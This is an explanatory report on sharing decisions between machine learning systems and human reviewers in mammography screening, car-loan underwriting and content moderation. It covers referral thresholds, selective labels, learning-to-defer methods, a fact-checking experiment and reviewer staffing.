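# Sharing decisions between machine learning and people in medical diagnosis, loan approval and content moderation

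## The three decisions and the ways of sharing them with a machine

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. Hospitals use it to look for disease in medical images, lenders to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. A person used to make each of these decisions, and in most places a radiologist, loan officer or moderator still takes some part. This report calls that person the reviewer. Systems vary a good deal in how much of the decision they leave to the reviewer.

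### A mammogram, a car loan and a post

MASAI, a large randomised trial in southern Sweden, tested AI in 2021 and 2022 on routine mammograms, which are X-rays that can show breast cancer before a woman has symptoms. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. A program called Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that score 10 go to two radiologists, and the rest go to one. Transpara also marks suspicious areas on examinations that score 8 or higher, but the radiologist looks at these marks only after a first reading without them. Only radiologists can clear a woman or recall her for further tests. They can also take the images to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

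When a car buyer in the United States applies for credit through a dealership, lenders bid for the loan. Since 2013 one large lender has sent each application at random either to a human underwriter (the loan officer who accepts or refuses it and sets the price) or to a machine. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) followed about 2 million of these applications. They explain that the human underwriters use guidelines to place an applicant in a risk tier and charge that tier's interest rate. The machine makes the lending decision in the underwriter's place, using an equation that estimates the risk of default (failure to repay) from facts such as income and credit score.

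When a user reports a post on Facebook, one model predicts whether it is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system acts on the prediction. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), that system can delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human reviewers for a final decision. Users whose posts are deleted can appeal. Meta has since begun moving to what it calls AI-first enforcement. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, people still handle the most complex cases and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

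### Scores, thresholds and errors

All three machines compute a score, a number that rises as a case looks more like past cases of cancer, default or rule-breaking. A threshold turns the score into an action. A false positive flags a harmless case, and a false negative misses a harmful one. If a platform requires a higher score before it removes a post, it will take down fewer harmless posts and leave up more harmful ones. Meta made that trade-off in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its filters would require "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

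In the Swedish trial, 53,043 women went through AI-supported screening, radiologists recalled 1,110 of them, and screening found 338 cancers (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). Doctors diagnosed cancer in another 82 women over the next two years (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026). The remaining counts can be found by subtraction. For example, screening found no cancer in 772 of the recalled women.

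| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 338 | 772 | 1,110 |
| Cleared | 82 | 51,851 | 51,933 |
| Total | 420 | 52,623 | 53,043 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases, here the women with cancer, that the process catches. It was 80.5% (338 of 420). Specificity is the share of harmless cases, here the women without cancer, that the process clears. It was 98.5% (51,851 of 52,623). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two figures. Both figures measure radiologists and the machine working together, so nobody can work out the machine's own accuracy from them.

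About seven in ten of the recalled women had no cancer, even though the specificity was 98.5%. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the women screened had the disease, so even a low rate of false alarms among healthy women meant more false alarms than cancers. The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

Counts like these need a reference answer, the verdict that researchers treat as correct. For a recalled woman, it comes from the further tests, with a tissue sample to confirm any cancer. For a cleared woman, it is the absence of a cancer diagnosis over the next two years or so, which is weaker evidence because a slow tumour can stay hidden for longer. A longer follow-up adds cancers to the "cleared" row, which lowers sensitivity. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health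 Service, follow-up ran to 39 months, and sensitivity was 43.7% for the first radiologist and 54.1% for the machine. These figures are for a single reader, while the Swedish ones cover a whole screening process, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

A score can rank cases well without being a probability. A score is calibrated if it matches frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 turn out positive. Transpara's score is not calibrated. It places roughly a tenth of examinations at each level, so some 5,300 of the 53,043 women would have scored 10. Even if all 420 cancers were among them, only 8% of those women would have had cancer. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used a sample that deliberately included a high proportion of cancers, and there the share with cancer at a score of 10 was close to half. A reviewer therefore cannot infer a woman's chance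 of cancer from a score of 10 without knowing which population she comes from.

Calibration is not enough either. A machine that gave every woman in the Swedish trial a score of 0.008 would be well calibrated but useless for choosing whom to recall.

### Six designs, from human alone to machine as decider

In rough order of growing machine authority, the main ways of dividing the work are these.

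1. Human alone. No machine output reaches the reviewer. In standard European breast screening a second radiologist reads every mammogram and can catch what the first one missed. A loan officer or moderator working alone has no such check unless the organisation adds one.

2. Assistant. The machine gives a prediction and a person makes every final decision. The reviewer can stop a machine error with an override, a decision against the machine's recommendation. Nobody stops the reviewer's own errors. Machine errors also get through when the reviewer follows the output although their own evidence should have prevailed, a failure known as automation bias.

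3. Second reader. The machine judges the case separately, and its disagreement brings in more people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the machine's result. A score above a preset level sent the examination to a consensus meeting even if both had passed it. In another version the machine replaces one of the two radiologists. The people at the meeting can stop an error that only one side has made, but a cancer that everyone misses never reaches them.

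4. Triage. The machine sets how much human attention a case gets, or how soon. The Swedish trial used scores to choose between one radiologist and two, and Meta orders its review queue by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation. A reviewer can still stop an error, with less help or later. A wrongly low score costs a woman her second radiologist, and it leaves a harmful post up for longer.

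5. Selective automation. The machine decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. Computer scientists call this referral "deferral", and Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, group such systems under the heading "Learning to Abstain". A platform might remove every post above a high threshold, leave up every post below a low one, and send reviewers whatever falls in between, the referral band. Reviewers can stop errors inside the band. A confident mistake outside it meets no reviewer at all.

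6. Decider. The machine decides every case, and people act only on appeals, samples or exceptions. The car lender's machine belongs here. Unless a sample happens to include the case, the person on the receiving end has to notice the error and object. That works badly for errors in someone's favour: a borrower who gets an unaffordable loan has little reason to appeal, and neither has a scammer whose post stays up.

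One system can combine several designs. The Swedish trial used both triage and assistance. Meta automates the clear cases, uses triage for the unclear ones and also hears appeals.

Users in the European Union filed 165 million appeals against moderation decisions through platforms' internal channels over two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of the decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. The 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people who think a platform has wronged them are the most likely to appeal.

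The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between these designs. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, reserve it for systems where the machine has control and people correct it, and use "AI-in-the-loop" where a person decides with a machine's support. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply it to anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision. They warn that policymakers often add such a person to make up for a machine's failings, but in ways that make the person likely to fail. A reviewer may have the authority to stop an error but lack the time or information to spot it.

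### How the sectors differ

The sectors differ most in volume. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how a radiologist in a screening programme interprets hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. *How technology detects violations*, published by Meta, reports that the company removes millions of posts and accounts every day.

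| | Mammogram | Car loan application | Reported post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Hundreds of images a week per radiologist | About 2 million applications in one lender's experiment | Millions of removals a day on Facebook and Instagram |
| Time allowed | Days | Short, since other lenders are bidding | Very short if the post is spreading |
| Cost of a false positive | Anxiety, further tests, sometimes a needless biopsy | A sound borrower goes without credit and the lender without the profit | A legitimate post or account disappears |
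| Cost of a false negative | A later diagnosis, often of a more advanced cancer | The lender loses money and the borrower may lose the car | Harm to the people who see the post or whom it targets |
| Reversibility | Further tests correct a false alarm; nothing gives back the time lost on a missed cancer | A refused applicant can try elsewhere; a lender cannot easily undo a loan | The platform can restore a post, perhaps after its moment has passed |
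| When the truth becomes known | After tests if recalled; over about two years if cleared | Over the life of the loan, with default likeliest around 24 months in, as Jansen and colleagues found; never if refused | No later event settles it, so the reference answer is another person's judgement |
| What people may know that the machine does not | A lump that the woman has noticed | The borrower's explanation of a thin credit file | Who posted it, and why |

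Lenders call the knowledge in the last row "soft information", meaning anything known about a case that is not in the machine's data. It exists in the other two sectors as well. Swedish radiologists call back a woman who reports a lump if they cannot safely judge her mammogram normal, whatever the image score. In moderation, TSPA's *Common Automation Models* gives the example of a video that a human rights group posts to document war crimes and a terrorist organisation posts as propaganda. Only the first use may be acceptable. Soft information can also mislead, as when an underwriter believes a borrower's untrue explanation because the borrower is likeable.

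### Selective labels

When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. The lender's records therefore show repayment only for the people it chose to lend to. Selective labels is the name for this gap, which arises whenever the truth comes out only for cases decided one way. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states it compactly. Let Y* be the true outcome, with 1 for repayment, and let Z be 1 if the lender made the loan and 0 if it did not. The lender observes only

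Y = Z × Y*

For a refused applicant, Z is 0, so Y is also 0 whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan. This zero marks a missing outcome, and a machine that treats it as a loan default will learn to repeat past refusals.

Dropping the refused applicants from the data does not solve the problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on the remaining cases estimates whether an applicant will repay given that a human underwriter already expected them to. Its builders wanted to know whether an applicant will repay, whatever the underwriter expected.

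The damage grows when the underwriter had soft information. Suppose 100 people with thin credit files apply and 50 of them would repay. An underwriter talks to each one and lends to 40, of whom 36 repay. The records show 90% repayment among thin-file borrowers. A machine trained on those records, without the conversations, will rate all 100 as good risks. If it lends to all of them, half will default.

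Even the car-loan experiment has this problem. Random assignment made the machine's applications comparable with the underwriters', but only 140,000 of about 2 million applications became loans. The lender cannot observe repayment for the other 93%, which include refusals and lost bids.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists instances of missing labels in diagnosis, credit repayment and content moderation, though the problem is not equally severe in all three. A patient who is not recalled gets no biopsy, but a missed cancer often becomes apparent within a few years. An unreviewed post has no label only because nobody has looked at it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes labels that people assign from outcomes that depend on the decision, and moderation mostly uses labels that people assign. A platform can pay someone to check a sample of the posts it left alone,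 which costs much less than lending to people whom a bank expects to default.

### Volume and context

The volume of cases pushes all three sectors towards automation. Screening programmes are short of radiologists. The Swedish procedure cut the number of readings by 44.2%, while at least one radiologist still read every examination. Meta says that even thousands of reviewers could not check everything themselves. In June, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company wanted AI to take over more than 90% of review work for certain formats by the end of 2026.

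The need to judge context is a reason to involve people. Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the new systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. These accounts could both be accurate, because the average can improve while decisions on the posts that depend most on context get worse. Meta's statement gave no breakdown by language or type of post.

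People do not always do better on complicated cases, though. In the car-loan experiment, Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine did better on complex and risky ones. The machine's advantage was also larger where an underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's, so some of that advantage may come from the underwriters' incentives.

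## Choosing which cases the machine decides

Selective automation usually sends the hard cases to people, but the car lender's underwriters did worst on the hard loans. Whether a case is worth referring depends on how likely the machine and the reviewer each are to get it wrong, how serious the mistakes would be, and how much time and money the review would take.

### A referral rule from expected costs

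Take a platform that checks reported posts with a calibrated score x. Suppose that a wrong removal costs 1, a missed violation costs 4 and a review costs 0.1. Reviewers err on 10% of posts, whether or not the post breaks the rules. The expected cost of each option is then:

- Keep the post: 4x, because it is a violation with probability x.
- Remove it: 1 − x.
- Refer it: 0.1 + 0.1 × [4x + (1 − x)], which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.3x. The first 0.1 pays for the review, and the rest is the reviewer's chance of error times the cost of that error.

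The platform should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. For a post scored 0.3, the expected loss is 1.2 for keeping it, 0.7 for removing it and 0.29 for referring it, so it goes to a reviewer. For a post with score x, keeping has a lower expected loss than referring when 4x < 0.2 + 0.3x, which means a score below about 0.05. Removing has a lower expected loss than referring when 1 − x < 0.2 + 0.3x, which means a score above about 0.62. Posts with scores between these two thresholds are in the referral band and go to a reviewer.

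The band sits low on the scale because a missed violation counts as four times as bad as a wrongful removal. Without reviewers, the platform would remove every post scored above 0.2, where 4x equals 1 − x. Reviewers catch violations scored between 0.05 and 0.2 that the machine would have left up, and they keep legitimate posts scored between 0.2 and 0.62 that it would have removed.

If reviewers err at rate e and the other costs stay the same, the band runs from (0.1 + e)/(4 − 3e) to (0.9 − e)/(1 + 3e).

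| Reviewers' error rate | Machine keeps posts below | Machine removes posts above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 44% or more | 0.20 | 0.20 (no referrals) |

Even perfect reviewers should not see every post, because each review costs something. As reviewers get worse, the band of posts sent to them narrows from both ends, mostly from the top. A higher cost per review also narrows the band, which matters when staff are limited.

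A single error rate can be misleading when reviewers make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose they miss 20% of violations but wrongly remove only 5% of legitimate posts. If x is the probability that a post is a violation, the expected loss from referral is 0.1 + 0.8x + 0.05(1 − x), and the machine should refer posts when x is between 0.05 and 0.49. Because these reviewers would leave up too many likely violations, the machine should remove more posts without referring them.

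### Chow's rule and its weak point

Chow published the original version of this rule in 1970, as a "reject option" for pattern-recognition machines. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two possible answers. Every error carries a penalty of 1, and declining to answer carries a fixed penalty c. The machine answers when the probability is below c or above 1 − c, and declines in between. If c is 0.2, it declines when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that the penalty for declining must be lower than the expected penalty for answering. With two answers, c must therefore be below 0.5, the expected penalty for a random guess.

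Chow's rule doesn't specify what happens to a case after the machine declines it. In the platform example, the case goes to a reviewer. If both kinds of error count as a loss of 1, c is the cost of a review plus the reviewers' error rate. Both are 0.1 in the example, whatever the score, so c is 0.2.

The rule depends heavily on calibration. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that it is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which nobody does in practice. If 10% of the posts scored 0.04 actually break the rules, the platform leaves them up at an expected cost of 0.40 each, when a review would have cost 0.23. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule does badly when the probability estimates are far off, and proposed separate thresholds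 for each class. Another remedy is to skip the formula, try many pairs of thresholds on cases with known answers, and keep the pair with the lowest total cost.

### Learning to defer

If reviewers get every post whose score falls within a band that includes 0.3, they get all the posts scored 0.3, even those of a type they get wrong half the time. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, proposed estimating both the machine's error and the person's error for each case. They rank cases by the person's expected error minus the machine's and give the machine the cases at the top. They try different cut-offs to decide how many cases the machine gets.

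One test of dividing cases between doctors and a machine used photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images, and a machine that decided every image made errors on about 4%. The best division of the images lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%, so replacing the doctors, which a simple comparison would have favoured, would have led to more errors than sharing the work.

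Part of the gain came from how unevenly the machine's mistakes were spread across the images. The machine made none on about 40% of them and far more than average on a small group, which could go to doctors. The rest came from the doctors' freed time, which let several of them judge each remaining image. Even if a machine's mistake counts as ten times worse than a doctor's, giving the machine cases on which it makes no mistakes does no harm, but those cases are hard to identify beforehand.

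Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained the predictor and the referral rule together. The usual method gives the machine one extra answer. For a post, the answers would be "keep", "remove" and "refer", and during training "refer" counts as correct whenever the human expert got that post right. Training can then focus on the cases the machine will decide, and it needs only a sample of the expert's past decisions. Later versions add a penalty for each referral. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the penalty is a fixed β, plus α if the expert is wrong, which has the same form as the platform's calculation. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites extensions to several experts, to a changing set of experts and to control over how much work each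 one gets.

A jointly trained system may need retraining if the price of a review goes up, while a platform that sends cases within a band of calibrated scores to reviewers can recompute its two thresholds in a minute. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adapts to new review costs without retraining.

The more serious omission is that reviewers adjust to the cases they receive. The 2024 paper defines the expert as a "fixed predictor", someone whose answer to a given case never changes. Suppose one post in ten in a moderator's queue breaks the rules. If the platform then automates the obvious cases, perhaps four in ten of the remaining posts will be violations. A moderator who still expects one in ten will clear too many, and one who has noticed the change will be stricter. In both cases the old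 accuracy figures are a poor guide to performance on the new queue. Reviewers may also put in less effort when they see a confident prediction. Gao and colleagues observe that many theoretical models do not account for how the presentation of advice changes people's answers.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) estimate the effect in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (revised August 2026). In their example, people check whether statements are true, and the machine takes over the statements it rates as probably true. If people judged the rest as before, they would get 61.2% right. If they knew that true statements were scarcer among the rest and adjusted, they would get a predicted 65.3% right. Both figures are calculations, because the experiment did not include this design.

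### Measuring how people respond to a score

Agarwal and colleagues' method avoids the need for a theory of how reviewers think. It works like this:

1. Calibrate the machine's score, so that x is the probability that the statement is true.
2. Show people statements together with their scores, and record how often people are right at each score. Call this V(x).
3. Work out how often the machine would be right alone. It picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x, written max(x, 1 − x). That is 90% at a score of 0.9 and also at 0.1.
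4. Let the machine decide wherever max(x, 1 − x) exceeds V(x), and refer the rest.

Distrust, overconfidence and laziness all affect V(x), and the designer does not have to separate their effects. If reviewers were perfectly rational, V(x) would never fall below the machine's line, because they could always copy the machine's answer. At any score where V(x) is below the line, reviewers are overriding the machine too often.

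The same curve can be used to decide whether to show reviewers the score. Suppose that half the referred statements score 0.4 and half score 0.6. Reviewers who know only the average score have accuracy V(0.5), while those who see each score have the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, the second figure is at least as high, so showing the score cannot lower accuracy. Where the curve bends downwards, hiding some of the information can raise accuracy. The curve could bend this way if a precise score made people stop looking for evidence.

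To predict how well an untried design would work, the method needs one strong assumption, that a reviewer's accuracy depends only on the probability the score conveys. A reviewer must be equally accurate when told "0.7" and when told "either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances". This holds, for instance, if reviewers are rational and their own evidence is independent of the machine's given the true answer. It tends to fail when reviewers and the machine rely on the same evidence.

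### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. The model had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that increased with their accuracy.

Participants were right 62% of the time when the machine's score was 0.5, where the machine did no better than chance. They did worse than the machine when the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The best design therefore referred statements scored between 0.33 and 0.69 to people. The curve of participants' accuracy against the score was close enough to convex that reviewers should see the score.

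Stage two, in September 2024, tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants. Each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five designs.

| Design | Accuracy expected from stage one | Accuracy in stage two |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Machine alone | 73.3% | No participants needed |
| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Selective automation, score hidden | 74.8% | 74.7% |
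| Selective automation, score shown | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The fifth design replaced the exact score with one of three levels, and people who decided everything with its help reached 72.5%.

The predictions were accurate to within 1.6 points. The largest error was for people alone, probably because statements that are easy for the machine are also slightly easier for people. Selective automation with the score shown scored 1.6 points higher than the machine alone and 2.6 points higher than assisted people, and both differences were statistically significant. People alone were not very good at the task, since answering "true" every time would have scored 65.4%. They still improved the result because they worked only on the statements where the machine was close to guessing.

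Showing the score on referred statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, so almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best possible statistical combination of the machine's scores and people's own probability estimates. It reached 75.3%, so a better way of combining them would have gained very little over selective automation.

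People assisted by the machine fell short mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the machine's score would have added only 0.1. This pattern may not apply to professionals, since earlier work by Agarwal, Moehring and others found that radiologists gave the machine's evidence too little weight but were not overconfident about their own.

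### The same people with a stronger machine

V(x) describes people, so in principle it still applies when the machine changes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, without running a new experiment on people. They gave the model web access, had it score a sample of 5,000 of the statements, and combined its calibrated scores with the 2024 participants' curve.

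| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation, score shown | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements referred | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy was about the same whether assisted people or the machine decided every statement. With GPT-5.6 Sol, giving people the final say on every statement would lower accuracy by more than three points. The best design still refers about one statement in seven to people, but it is less than half a point more accurate than full automation. The gain is small because most referred statements now score near the edges of the band, where reviewers are barely better than the machine.

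These figures leave out the cost of reviews. The platform would pay for about 20 reviews per error prevented with GPT-4o, and about 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, only statements scored very close to 0.5 would be worth referring.

The machine's true performance is probably better than 86.4%. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the reference answer, and in 12 of them the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous, though the sample is small. Faulty reference answers also distort calibration by making a machine that is rightly confident look unsure, which pushes its scores towards the middle and into the referral band. Some of the 13.9% in that band may be there for this reason.

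The projection also assumes that people would be as accurate on statements that GPT-5.6 Sol scores at 0.6 as they were on statements that GPT-4o scored at 0.6. This may be optimistic, because a statement that still gets an uncertain score from a much stronger machine after a web search is likely to be harder for people too. If so, even the small remaining gain is an overestimate.

The band from 0.33 to 0.69 is specific to this experiment's participants and task. The participants were members of the public judging politically neutral statements, so they had little reason to want a particular answer. A moderator judging a post about an election might have one. The experiment also counted the two kinds of error equally, unlike the platform example or cancer screening. The method can weight the errors differently, but the designer then needs two curves in place of V(x), one for the share of violations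 that reviewers miss at each score and one for the share of legitimate posts that they remove. Hospitals, lenders and platforms should use the procedure but measure their own reviewers.

### Why pairs usually fall short of their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person and a machine together did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

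The average combines gains and losses. The pair beat both members where people were better than the machine (0.46), but did worse than the machine alone where the machine was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. This fits the data, though they did not test it directly.

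More than 95% of the systems in that analysis left the final decision to a person, so the result mostly applies to the assistant design. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and machines in advance. They showed a small gain (0.22) that could have been due to chance.

Newer experiments with generative AI, which writes text or makes images, show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect and analyse such experiments from 420 papers. Pairs of a person and a machine again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better member of the pair alone (−0.35). Leaving out the outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20. Experiments that divided the work into separate subtasks had better results, but this finding was exploratory, and those experiments may also differ in other ways.

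### Overlapping information

A person and a machine who decide together can mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the two rely on independent evidence, a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance. But if the machine has only reread the test result that the doctor has already seen, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation will treat many healthy people.

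The example of independent flags comes from Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, who built a general theory of the problem. In their model, the person and the machine each draw on clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but wrongly treats the two as independent. Let p, h and a be the precision of what is known at the outset, of the person's evidence and of the machine's, where precision is one divided by the variance. The expected squared error is 1/(p + h) for the person alone and 1/(p + a) for the machine alone. For the person with advice it is

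1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a.

The second term is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. With p and h both set to 1, the formula gives these errors:

| Machine's precision | Overlap | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 |
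| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

If less than half of the machine's information overlaps with the person's, advice always helps the person. Above one half, advice harms the person's decisions until the machine's precision, a, exceeds (p + h)(2λ − 1). With an overlap of 0.6, this threshold is 0.4. Above it, the pair does better than either member alone until the machine's precision reaches about 1.2, after which the machine does better alone. In this example, the pair never does best when the overlap is above 0.75, so the person should decide alone while the machine is weaker, and the machine should decide alone once it is stronger.

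Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as machines improve, if they keep using the same kinds of data. Better machines would then eventually replace the person in the decision, but only because people in the model never learn to discount what they already knew. A rational person would gain from the advice, or at least lose nothing. Training reviewers, or showing them which part of the machine's evidence is new, could therefore keep the pair useful for longer. Building machines to detect what reviewers tend to miss could also help.

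This is a theory, and the paper leaves measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research. Overlap was probably low in the fact-checking experiment, where people's unaided judgements correlated only weakly with the machine's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). It may be much higher when a radiologist and a machine assess the same mammogram. In that setting, V(x) is still a sound measurement of the design in which the hospital collected it, but it is a riskier basis for predicting how an untried design would perform.

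### When a pair beats both its members

A machine and a reviewer can be more accurate together than either is alone only if each is right on some cases that the other gets wrong. Suppose the machine is right on 90 cases in 100 and the reviewer on 85. If the reviewer also gets the machine's ten errors wrong, choosing between their answers can't get more than 90 cases right. If the reviewer is right on all ten, a perfect choice between their answers would get all 100 right.

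Sharing decisions also requires a way to identify the cases on which the person or the machine is better. In the assistant design, the reviewer must do this by knowing when to defer to the machine. The people judging bird photographs apparently knew when to defer, but the people judging hotel reviews did not. For the assistant design to outperform both the reviewer and the machine working alone, V(x) averaged over all cases must exceed the accuracy of each. In stage two of the fact-checking experiment, assisted people were 72.3% accurate, which was better than unaided people (68.9%) but worse than the machine alone (73.3%).

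Selective automation requires less of reviewers because the score determines which cases they review. It beats the machine alone when, within some range of scores, reviewers outperform the machine by more than the reviews cost, even if they do worse than it on average. Reviewers who did worse than GPT-4o overall still improved on its results under selective automation.

An organisation can check this only if it measures the person, the machine and the pair on comparable cases. Few researchers measure all three. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the machine working alone, so most of the published results don't show whether the pair did better than either the person or the machine alone.

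## Matching referrals to the number of reviewers

The cost-based band is calculated on the assumption that a platform can buy as many reviews as it wants at a fixed price. In practice, the platform has a limited number of reviewers on shift. If the band contains more posts than they can handle, the rest wait, and the delay itself does harm.

### How many people a band needs

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, a review takes one minute and a reviewer works six productive hours. Each reviewer then handles 360 posts a day.

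| Share of posts referred | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 139 |
| 2% | 200,000 | 556 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 2,778 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 27,778 |

Real platforms can be much larger. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. At one minute a post, those reviewers could have examined 0.27% of the posts. The other 99.7% had to be handled by software or left unchecked.

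### Most flagged posts are harmless

Suppose 0.1% of the 10 million posts break the rules, and the machine has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 violations. It also flags 1% of the 9,990,000 legitimate posts, or 99,900. Fewer than 9% of the 109,400 flagged posts are violations.

Checking all of them would take 304 reviewers, who would spend more than 90% of their time on legitimate posts. A more sensitive machine would hardly help, since even perfect sensitivity would raise the share of violations among the posts they check to only 9.1%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would increase that share to 49% and reduce the number of reviewers needed to 55.

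A queue full of harmless posts can also make reviewers less accurate. People miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more just because targets became rarer. The searchers could still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners show a similar pattern. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one item in ten is a target, roughly as in the flagged queue. If reviewers missed 40% of the 9,500 flagged violations, the platform would catch only 57% of all violations, even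 though the machine flagged 95% of them.

That figure may be too pessimistic for moderation. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. The effect of rarity also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they had previously left out. Moderators who seldom hear whether they were right might therefore start removing posts they used to allow as violations become rarer. A platform needs to measure whether its own reviewers start to miss more violations or remove more acceptable posts.

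### Why a busy queue is a slow one

Utilisation is the share of reviewers' available time that they spend on reviews. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average time from a post's arrival to its decision is

average review time / (1 − utilisation).

| Utilisation | Time to a decision, for one-minute reviews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes |
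| 80% | 5 minutes |
| 90% | 10 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 100 minutes |

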